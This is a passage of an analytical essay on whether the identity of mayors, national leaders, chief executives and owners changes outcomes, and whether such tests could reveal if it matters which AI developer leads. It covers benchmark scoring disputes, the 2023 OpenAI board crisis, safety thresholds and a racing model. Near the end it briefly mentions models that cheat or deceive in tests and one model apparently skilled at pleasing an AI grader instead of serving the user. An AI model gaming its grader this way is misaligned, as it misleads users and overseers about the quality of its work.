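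No method detected an effect of the mayor's party on the number of police officers, spending on police, crime or arrests. The largest estimated effect on the number of officers was about 2.5% of the average. For crime, the estimate from close elections ruled out an increase under Democrats of more than 0.32 crimes per 100 residents, about 5% of the average of 6.6. Earlier evidence was much less precise. Ferreira and Gyourko had found no significant effect on robberies, but their curved fit was also consistent with over 60% more robberies under Democrats.

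Party control may have affected who the police hire and arrest. In close elections, a Democratic victory raised the share of officers who are Black by about one percentage point, from an average of 9.5%, but the other two methods showed no change. Some estimates, depending on the method, also suggested that Black people made up a slightly smaller share of those arrested. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues treat both findings as tentative, which seems right given how many outcomes they tested.

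These studies leave several explanations open. Policy changes may be too small or too slow to show up in results within a few years, as Dynes and Holbein suspect. The parties may also reach similar results through different policies. For example, Republicans may reduce abortions by restricting clinics, and Democrats by making birth control easier to get. A state's economy also depends on many things its government barely controls, such as national recessions.

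In Sweden, by contrast, Pettersson-Lidbom found that unemployment rates were 7% lower under left-wing local governments, partly because those governments employed 4% more workers. A council reduces unemployment directly when it hires an unemployed person, whereas a mayor who wants less crime has to find money for officers, who then have to deter crime.

### When party control matters more

The best evidence that disagreement between the parties increases the effect of party control on policy comes from the states. Caughey and colleagues measured the distance between the median Democrat and the median Republican in each state's legislature from 1993 onwards. For each additional standard deviation of distance, the effect of moving from no Democratic control to full control grew by about 0.05 points on their policy scale. Where the two medians coincided, the model implied an effect of about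 zero, as Downs would have predicted. This pattern could have other causes, because polarisation isn't randomly assigned, but it persisted when they allowed the effect to vary by state and by year.

Party control changes a policy only if the parties disagree about that specific decision. Mayors of the two parties may disagree about crime in general and still spend similar amounts on police. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues note that a conservative who wants more officers usually also wants a smaller government, and these aims conflict.

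Winners also need the power to act on their views. Mayors share control of the police with councils and states, and face civil service rules, tight budgets and police unions. But there is surprisingly little evidence that a mayor's party matters more when the mayor has more formal power. De Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw expected larger effects on spending in cities where the mayor runs the administration than in cities with an appointed manager. They found the reverse, with estimates of $88 per resident in mayor-run cities and $106 in manager-run cities, but both estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Some mayors borrowed what they could not raise in taxes, which suggests that formal powers may be a poor guide to how much discretion a mayor has.

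Party control can take time to change policy, but the effect may not usually keep growing. In one study, Democratic mayors took two years to increase spending, and the difference then stayed about the same until at least the sixth year. In another, the effect of a governor's party on state policy grew little after the first year.

### What the null results can't rule out

Results could still take longer to appear than policies. A change to primary schools may affect wages 20 years later, after several changes of government. Dynes and Holbein found no effects up to eight years after a change of control, but warn that these estimates don't fully account for later changes of party. Their main method could also miss a slow effect. It fits a separate straight-line trend for each state, so if a party's policies improve an outcome a little every year, the estimated trend may include part of that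 improvement.

The averages may also hide effects on particular outcomes. The 28 measures included consumer prices, which Dynes and Holbein agree are largely outside a state's control. Including such measures makes party control look less important on average, but doesn't show whether it affects the outcomes a state can change. In the policing study, the estimates for the race and sex of police chiefs were too imprecise to be very useful.

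None of these studies measured rare disasters, which is a more serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophe. They measured outcomes such as income and crime, which every state or city has every year. A party could match its rival on those outcomes and still create a higher risk of disaster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city suffers a financial collapse in 1% of terms under party A and 0.5% under party B, so electing A doubles the risk. In 1,000 near-tied elections, half won by each party, we would expect about five collapses under A and two or three under B, a gap that luck alone often produces. Researchers would need more than 9,000 near-ties to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The policing study covered nearly every medium and large American city that elects a mayor and had 3,254 elections, most of them not close.

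Dynes and Holbein think politicians in both parties may avoid their riskiest proposals because they fear voters would punish them, but they doubt that this fear explains why ordinary results are so similar. If they are right, the similarity partly depends on voters being able to remove a government after it fails.

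## Do individual leaders, managers and owners change results?

Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a few founders, executives and investors make most of its important decisions. Research on individual rulers, managers and owners is therefore more relevant to AI developers than research on parties. The selection problem is just as bad, though. Countries often change leaders because the economy is weak, and boards dismiss chief executives when profits fall, so a change in results around a change of leader is weak evidence that the new leader caused it. Few of these people win their positions in close elections, so researchers have instead studied leaders who died or fell ill, and the order in which leaders happened to serve.

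### National leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for changes in economic growth after a national leader died of natural causes or in an accident, because the timing of such a death has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have economic or political causes. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough growth data before and after. Growth changed sharply after some of them. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash, and then grew by 2.4% a year.

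The average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if some leaders were better than their successors and others worse. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Let σ² be the variance of a country's growth from year to year, and let θ be the extra growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation better than average. They compared the T = 5 years before each death with the five years after. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the change in average growth has a variance of

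2σ²/T + 2θ²

The first term is ordinary noise and the second comes from the leaders. Dividing the total by the noise gives a ratio, J = 1 + Tθ²/σ², which equals 1 if leaders make no difference. The estimated ratio was 1.31. With a σ of six percentage points, this implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. If leaders made no difference, a ratio this high would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In a second test, which ranked each change among those in the same country's other years, the corresponding probability was about 2%.

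Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies. The ratio was 1.62 for 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of about 2.1 points, and 1.00 for 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats, growth changed most after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, and did not detectably change after the deaths of 15 whose countries had them. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter where institutions are weak. Parties and legislatures might have stopped Machel's disastrous policies, but they might also have blocked Deng Xiaoping's successful ones. Democracies also choose leaders differently and can remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken could not cleanly separate these explanations.

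The difference between the ratios for autocrats and democrats is uncertain. If the deaths are independent, chance alone gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.26 for 29 deaths and 0.30 for 22, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too rare for their data to show one.

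### How much of a leader's record is luck?

A leader's term can coincide with a boom for reasons unrelated to the leader. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) measure how much such coincidence contributes. They first calculate how much of the variation in a result, such as growth, seems to be explained by who is leader. Then they repeat the calculation many times, each time randomly shuffling the order of the leaders' terms within each country but keeping the length of each term and the growth figures the same. If the real order explains no more than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it mattered who was in charge.

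In this invented example, leader A serves for four years and leader B for two.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, in % | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Real terms | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Shuffled terms | B | B | A | A | A | A |

In the real order, growth averages 1.5% under A and 5.5% under B, and the difference between the leaders' averages accounts for 93% of the variance in growth. In the shuffled order, it accounts for 23%. But with only two possible orders, the real one would have the higher percentage half the time by chance, so the test needs many leaders and terms of different lengths.

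When Berry and Fowler assigned the mayors of large American cities to random periods, the mayors seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth, because cities differ and good years tend to follow good years. The mayors' real terms also explained 61%, so that figure alone is not evidence that mayors affect employment growth.

The test found that national leaders affect growth. Their real terms explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for shuffled terms, and only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order. Using simulations to interpret that gap, Berry and Fowler estimated that differences among leaders account for about a quarter of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly Jones and Olken's estimate. This agreement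 is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Jones and Olken's study could exaggerate the effect of leaders, because a sudden death may disrupt a country whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler used every change of leader, and disruption would, if anything, make their test miss real effects. Their test could be unreliable if results determined how long leaders stayed in office, but this made little difference in simulations.

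Berry and Fowler also found little sign of leader effects in stable democracies, where the shuffled terms explained as much as the real ones. They found effects in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy, and weaker evidence of them in permanent autocracies. But Easterly and Pennings, in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than leaders of democracies to have a statistically significant one. Growth varies more in autocracies, which makes any single leader's contribution harder to detect. Easterly and Pennings also found that average growth during a leader's time in office was largely useless as a measure of that leader's contribution. An AI company's record may similarly be a poor measure of its chief executive's contribution.

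Berry and Fowler found that American governors had no detectable effect on income or employment, but affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime. These effects hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans. Individual governors can therefore affect outcomes even where party control has very little effect.

### Executives who change companies

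When a chief executive spends a whole career at one company, statistics can't separate the executive's effect from the company's. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, therefore followed about 500 senior executives who worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999, for at least three years at each. They first removed the differences in results that they could attribute to the company, the year and changes in the company's circumstances, and then tested whether the remaining differences followed executives from one company to the next.

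Individual executives often made a difference. Adding their identities to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 78% to 83% for spending on research and development. When an executive changed companies, about two-thirds of their unusual level of research spending at the first reappeared at the second. Executives in the top quarter raised the return on assets by at least about three percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter lowered it by a similar amount. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) used the same approach in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* and found that managers also help to explain how exposed their companies are to market-wide swings.

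Boards don't choose executives at random, however, and Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured a causal effect. A board that has already decided to buy other companies may hire someone known for acquisitions. Bertrand and Schoar found almost no sign that policies began to change in the three years before the new executive arrived. This rules out a change that was already under way, but a board might have waited for its chosen executive before acting.

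*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tested this explanation by separating chief executives' departures that the board chose from those it did not. An early version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (introduced by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. Investment, borrowing, asset growth and profitability did not change abnormally after chief executives died, fell ill or, in some of the analysis, retired normally. The published article found unusually large policy changes after departures the board chose, especially where the company could probably draw on more candidates. Fee and colleagues also found no evidence that executives carry a style from one employer to the next, and argued that the usual statistical test for such styles is unsuitable.

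These findings suggest that chief executives still matter, since a board that wants a different strategy may need a different person to carry it out. But they also suggest that much of what looks like the effect of an executive's personality is the board's choice. If so, replacing an AI company's chief executive might change little when the same owners and board remain and don't want a change.

### When a chief executive dies or falls ill

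*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) argues that studies of average effects miss large differences between chief executives. It covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. Over the four days around a sudden death, the company's shares fell by about 1% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors evidently thought that some companies had lost an exceptional leader, and welcomed the change at others.

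Investors might overrate chief executives, so Jenter and colleagues followed the companies for three years. Those with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability barely changed after sudden deaths, as in Fee and colleagues' study, but individual companies' profitability rose or fell more than usual. This did not happen after deaths that followed an illness. Fee and colleagues had combined the two kinds of death, which may be why they found nothing unusual.

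Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, however, found a significant effect of chief executives on only one of nine company outcomes, the amount of cash held. Their test assumes that leaders affect results only while in office, but *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* found that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. Chief executives in Berry and Fowler's data served for about nine years on average, so with a delay that long, the test would credit roughly a third of a typical term's results to the wrong person. The test can also miss effects that explain less than about 15% of the variation. It is good evidence against the largest effects claimed for chief executives, but it doesn't rule out effects as large as those Jenter and colleagues found.

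Another approach is to study companies whose chief executive is temporarily absent. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) found that chief executives' hospital stays significantly affected profitability and investment, while those of other senior executives had no similar effect. The study covered 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. INSEAD (2020) describes the firms as small and medium-sized. In an earlier paper of the same title, Bennedsen and colleagues (2010) found that company results also worsened after chief executives or their close relatives died, but not after board members died.

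Studying chief executives' hospital stays avoids the problem of boards choosing executives to fit a plan, because the same person is in charge before and after. But it shows only that a company does worse when its chief executive can't work, which could be true even if any competent replacement would do equally well. Sudden deaths are better evidence on whether a different leading AI developer would change safety outcomes, because they allow a comparison between one leader and another.

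### New owners and patients' deaths

Few of these studies measure harm to the people a company serves. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) measure it in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, a study of American nursing homes after private-equity firms bought them. These firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years.

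Simply comparing death rates would be misleading, because private-equity firms don't choose nursing homes at random, and neither do patients. Gupta and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between homes by comparing each home with itself before and after the purchase. They accounted for patients' choices by using distance. People usually go to a nearby home, so a patient who lives closer to a private-equity home than to any other is more likely to enter one. If this relative distance is related to the patient's chance of dying only through the choice of home, it can stand in for random assignment.

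Private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, by about 10%. Their chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days increased by 1.7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues estimated about 20,000 additional deaths over 12 years. The homes employed fewer nursing staff, complied less well with standards of care, and spent more on interest, rent and fees to the owners.

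Strictly, the estimate applies only to patients whose choice of nursing home depends on distance. It also compares kinds of owner and averages over many of them, so it can't show that one private-equity firm is more dangerous than another. Still, it is strong evidence that a change of ownership can cause deaths in an industry with safety rules and inspectors. Gupta and colleagues thought that public subsidies and weak competition could make an owner's pursuit of profit conflict with the quality of care. Patients can rarely judge that quality in advance, and most users of an AI model are in a similar position.

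### Close shareholder votes

The regression discontinuity studies that come closest to measuring corporate conduct use shareholder votes. The running variable is the share of votes for a proposal, and the cutoff is usually 50%. In *The Vote Is Cast*, Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012) compared companies where governance proposals, such as removing takeover defences, narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Companies where a proposal passed gained value, and later made fewer acquisitions and spent less on buildings and equipment.

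Most of these votes are advisory, so passing a proposal only makes its adoption more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that narrowly passing a proposal raises the share price by 1% and the chance of adoption by 50 percentage points. If the price responds only to adoption, then adoption raises the company's value by 1%/0.5 = 2%. Cuñat and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate that adopting a governance proposal raises a company's value by 2.8%.

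Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, compared companies where a social or environmental shareholder proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed. Shares in the first group did about 0.9% better on the day of the vote, which implies that adopting a proposal added about 1.8% to a company's value. Those companies' profitability also improved later. This suggests that proposals that can attract half the votes don't hurt shareholders, but most social and environmental proposals in those years lost heavily. The results also don't show how much pollution or injury the proposals prevented.

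These near-ties may also not be decided by chance. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, found that management wins far more of the close votes than it loses, with a sharp break at 50%. McCrary found a similar pile-up in close votes on bills in Congress. The cause is probably similar too, since managers can often see votes arriving before the meeting and lobby shareholders who haven't voted yet. The method can't be used for a company whose founders hold most of the votes, because votes on outsiders' proposals there are never close.

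### Where few checks bind the person in charge

Founders often have more control over their companies than hired managers do, and their deaths have more extreme effects. Jenter and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 5.9% when a founder under 59 died suddenly, and rose by an average of 7.0% when the founder was over 65. Control seems to magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership, much as Jones and Olken found for autocrats without parties. Bennedsen and colleagues also found larger effects in family-controlled firms, growing firms and industries that depend on skilled staff. The leading AI developers are growing quickly and depend heavily on skilled staff. But they are also very large, and Jenter and colleagues found that shares fell after deaths at small companies but not at large ones.

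Sports coaches complicate this pattern. Berry and Fowler found their most consistent effects among coaches, who explained roughly 20 to 30% of the variation in how often their teams won. Yet owners can dismiss a coach at any time, and about a quarter of coaches in American professional football leave each year. Coaches directly control training and tactics, whereas mayors had no detectable effect on crime even in cities that give them more formal power. The most important checks are probably those that limit the decision itself, such as another body's veto or control of the budget. Leaders who can be dismissed may still have considerable freedom to act, and the threat of dismissal is not always credible. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days.

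The nursing home example suggests that ownership and incentives can matter as much as a leader's personality. A new owner can keep a home's building, patients and much of its staff but change what its managers have to achieve. If a cautious and a reckless AI executive answered to the same investors, with the same debts and need for revenue, their companies might differ less than their views on safety would suggest. A founder with a controlling vote would be freer to act on either kind of view.

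## Can a similar test be run on AI developers?

A close-election study of AI developers would need a score that decides who leads, a cutoff at which power changes hands, cases that don't affect one another, an outcome, and enough cases to tell an effect from luck. Bertoli and Hazlett treat districts as the units of such a study, and AI has no exact counterpart to them. The nearest equivalent is a period in which one developer stays in front, but these periods all happen in the same world, one after another.

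### No agreed vote count

An election has one official count, but AI companies compete on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), none of them official.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Both were tested on ARC-AGI-3, which gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. Anthropic's model led on the standard setup, according to two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's model led in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list from the test's makers that doesn't label the setups. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the two models roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index but far apart on tasks from Epoch's own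 work. Anthropic's model had a small lead on the index of another research firm, Artificial Analysis, according to *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), though OpenAI's cost less than a sixth as much to run.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's list | 97.7% | 100% |
| Epoch AI's capability index | roughly tied | roughly tied |
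| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 64.6 | 62.1 |

Astra's 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The dispute over such setups began in July, when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% using the standard software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a much higher score from software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

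ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Changing the software around one model moved its score by 37 points, while fewer than nine points separated the two companies' models on the standard setup in November. Either setup is reasonable. The standard one treats every company alike but may hold a model back in ways that a paying customer would not accept. An adapted one is closer to ordinary use but credits the model with its company's engineering.

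The 17-point gap on Epoch's work tasks may be partly luck. The two companies' previous models tied at 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so 17 points would equal less than two tasks.

Companies also lead at different things. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, ahead of the older Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering. Even a single index isn't very stable. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, which differs from Lee's figure by two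 points, as much as the lead Lee reported.

Researchers could choose one measure in advance, but their results would then apply only to leadership on that measure. They would still have to choose carefully, because the measure determines how many spells of leadership there are. On ARC Prize's list, the top ARC-AGI-3 score passed from OpenAI to Anthropic on 24 July 2026 and back to OpenAI on 2 September, and OpenAI then kept it. But on the standard setup, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI again in November.

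A running variable should also be something nobody can control exactly. AI developers decide when to release a model and which results to publish, and they can see a rival's score first. In November, new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appeared on ARC Prize's list within nine days. A company that waits until its model beats the latest score is much like a party leader who counts votes before calling a vote on a bill. A company may also have a better, unreleased model that public scores don't include.

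### Taking the lead brings no office

A mayor who wins by 100 votes gets all the powers of the office. A developer whose model scores 166 when its rival's scores 164 gains some customers and publicity, but no power that the rival lacks. Its influence over other companies and governments presumably grows with the size of its lead, so a two-point lead would add very little.

Regression discontinuity measures only the jump at the cutoff, which is a serious problem if the effect grows with the size of the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having A ahead instead of B lowers the world's risk by one unit for each month of lead. With a 12-month lead, the leader's identity would change the risk by 12 units. Because the difference shrinks to zero at a tie, even a perfectly executed study of near-ties would find no effect, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that who leads doesn't matter.

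A real cutoff could appear later. If the first developer to automate its own research then pulled away from the others, getting there a week earlier could matter a great deal. A near-tie would then be much more like a close election, but there would be only one to study.

A similar test could compare developers that narrowly won public tenders for AI with developers that narrowly lost, using the evaluators' scores as the running variable. This is an original proposal, not an established design. It could show how winning a contract affects a company's safety practices, but not how leading the whole field affects them.

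Another difficulty is finding a comparison group. Researchers can compare a city that narrowly elected a Democratic mayor with one that narrowly elected a Republican because neither mayor has much effect on the other city. But a leading AI developer affects the runner-up, which copies the leader or hurries to catch up, and hires the leader's staff. The runner-up also keeps building and selling its own models. When it takes the lead, it inherits the laws, leaks and habits left by the previous leader.

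Such carry-over can hide most of a real difference. Suppose that A's leadership causes nine units of harm per spell and B's causes six, and that the two take turns in front. If a third of the harm in each spell comes from the previous leader's models, A's spells will show

(2/3 × 9) + (1/3 × 6) = 8

units and B's will show seven. The true difference is three units, but the study would find one. Reactions by rivals could also exaggerate the difference, for example if the runner-up takes more risks whenever A leads.

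### Eight cases are not enough

Researchers can't compare rates of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have to measure something they can observe, such as reported incidents or the time a company spends on testing. But counting reported incidents would make a company that looks hard for misconduct by its models and publishes what it finds seem more dangerous than one that does neither, and testing time may have little connection with harm.

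Suppose that researchers nevertheless agreed on an outcome and found eight spells of leadership, four for each of two developers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome from one spell to another. The difference between the two developers' averages then has a standard error of

σ × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71σ

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, a study needs the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The smallest effect it could reliably detect is therefore

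2.8 × 0.71σ ≈ 2σ

If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average spell under one developer is worse than about 98% of spells under the other. The true threshold is higher, about 2.4σ, because eight cases also give a poor estimate of σ. Fitting a line on each side of a cutoff would raise it further.

Jones and Olken estimated that the effect of national leaders was only a quarter of the standard deviation of yearly economic growth. To detect a relative effect of that size between two AI developers, researchers would need about 250 spells for each. If a new spell began four times a year, it would take 125 years to observe all 500.

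Berry and Fowler's shuffling test wouldn't fix the study's problems. There are 70 ways to divide eight spells equally between two developers, so a two-sided test could reach the 5% level only if every spell under one developer were worse than every spell under the other. The spells also differ in other ways, because AI keeps growing more capable and gaining users. If harm rises by one unit with each spell and the developers alternate, the one that leads second will average one unit more harm than the other without being any worse.

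Including more companies would help a little. Bertoli and Hazlett describe studies that use a score, such as age or ideology, to sort politicians into two types. A researcher could similarly sort AI developers into more and less careful ones and include every period when any of them led. But the result would be about careful developers in general, and it would depend on how the researcher graded carefulness.

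### Before and after a change of lead

An event study follows an outcome before and after an event with a known date, such as one developer overtaking another. It doesn't require a close contest, and because it compares each company with itself, lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

A developer usually takes the lead by releasing a better model. If harm then rises, the cause could be the model's new abilities, which might have been just as harmful in a rival's model. The developer also knows about the release in advance, so it may have changed its practices months before the public learned that it was ahead.

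Event studies could provide more evidence about safety practice than about harm. Another original proposal is to compare how two companies behave when they lead and when they trail. Suppose A tests its models for 60 days when it leads and 40 when it trails, while B tests for 35 and 30. Leading adds 20 days of testing at A and five at B, which suggests that A uses a lead to be careful more than B does. The comparison would bear on the claim that some companies deserve to lead because of how they would use the extra time. It could mislead if A happened to lead when its models were most dangerous and needed the most testing.

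### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman

An unexpected change of management looks more like the sudden deaths that economists have studied. The best-known case in AI began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI was by most accounts the leading developer at the time. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Four of the six members backed the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The chairman, Greg Brockman, lost his seat and resigned from the company.

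OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the next five days. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether the affair was a fight between caution and speed, as many people saw it. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. But Toner later said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

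OpenAI's written safety policy became more detailed in the following weeks. In December 2023 the company published its Preparedness Framework, which described how it would test for catastrophic risks and allowed the board to overrule management's decisions about releases. But Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, both resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but *Fortune* reported that the team never received it.

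OpenAI set up a safety committee later that month, with Altman as a member. He left it in September, when it became an independent committee of the board. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

It is very hard to tell how much of this the crisis caused. Altman was away for five days, much too short a time to learn how OpenAI would have behaved under someone else. The lasting change was in the board, so the case is better evidence about boards than about chief executives. Unlike a death, the dismissal was a deliberate act by people already unhappy with how Altman ran the company. Some of what followed had begun before the dismissal, as OpenAI had announced the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in October. Competition was growing at the same time, and Google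 announced its Gemini models in December. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is no more reliable, because Leike took his safety expertise from OpenAI to Anthropic.

We can learn more from the crisis about who could replace the head of the leading developer. The board had the legal power to do it, but in practice it could not hold out against employees with a lucrative share sale coming up and an investor ready to hire them. If the dismissal had stood, much of OpenAI's staff might have moved to Microsoft under Altman, and his group there might soon have become the leading developer.

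### New governments and legal thresholds

A change of government can alter the rules for every developer in a country on a known date. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If American companies had then reduced their testing and companies elsewhere had not, that would be some evidence that the government's identity mattered. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day, and the attention it received gave American companies a separate reason to hurry. Developers in other countries are also a poor comparison group, because they compete with the American ones.

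State elections would supply more cases, including some close ones. But a company that has to obey a California law is unlikely to train a separate model for Texas, so much of the law's effect would reach the states used for comparison. At best, studies of governments could identify how a government affects developers' practices. That is part of what matters when the leader is a country, but such studies can't show whether one company is safer than another under the same government.

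Some laws apply only to models above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In principle, researchers could compare models just above and just below these cutoffs to learn how the legal duties affect safety practices at that size, regardless of who built the model.

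However, developers choose how much computing power to use, so they can stay just below a threshold. Few models are likely to fall near it, and the largest models from the leading companies may be far above it. If many models did cluster just below the threshold, that would at least show that developers want to avoid the duties that apply above it.

A company's own safety thresholds are even less suitable, because the company judges whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for speeding up AI research. According to the definition quoted by ptd, a model at that threshold helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Two companies could easily judge the same model differently by this standard.

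### Testing the models side by side

Controlled tests are the easiest way to get a large sample. A researcher can give models from several developers the same tasks thousands of times, regardless of which company leads, and count how often each model cheats, deceives or helps with something dangerous.

Particular models do differ in particular settings, and these tests can identify those differences. But the ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows how much the settings matter. Using the same software for every model in a safety test may hold one model back, but if the software is adapted to each model, they no longer take the same test. The grading can also go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

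More runs don't solve the problem of having few companies. If a model misbehaves in 2% of 10,000 runs, the margin of error for that model is only about 0.3 percentage points. But if each company's rate varies by about two points between releases, testing two releases from each of two companies leaves a standard error of two points on the difference between the companies. A million more runs of the same four models wouldn't reduce it. Models from the same company can also differ in surprising ways. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still beats the newer Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge grades the finished work.

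Random assignment in ordinary use would be more realistic than a laboratory test. As a further original proposal, a government buying AI for 200 offices could draw lots, give 100 of them one developer's model and 100 another's, and compare errors, security breaches and complaints after a year. The smallest effect it could reliably detect would be

2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.4σ

or a fifth of the effect needed with eight spells of leadership. Each developer's updates and support would count as part of the treatment, as they should, because they are part of what a customer gets. The lottery would not reveal how either company handles models that it hasn't released, or how its rivals would respond if it led the field.

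## Why might the outcome be the same whoever leads?

There is no good experiment on whether the leader's identity matters, so anyone who thinks it makes little difference has to rely on models and arguments. These offer two separate reasons. Competition may force any leader with a close rival to skimp on safety. The technical problems could also be too hard for careful and careless developers alike, even without a race.

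### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) contains the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s, using the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

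Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

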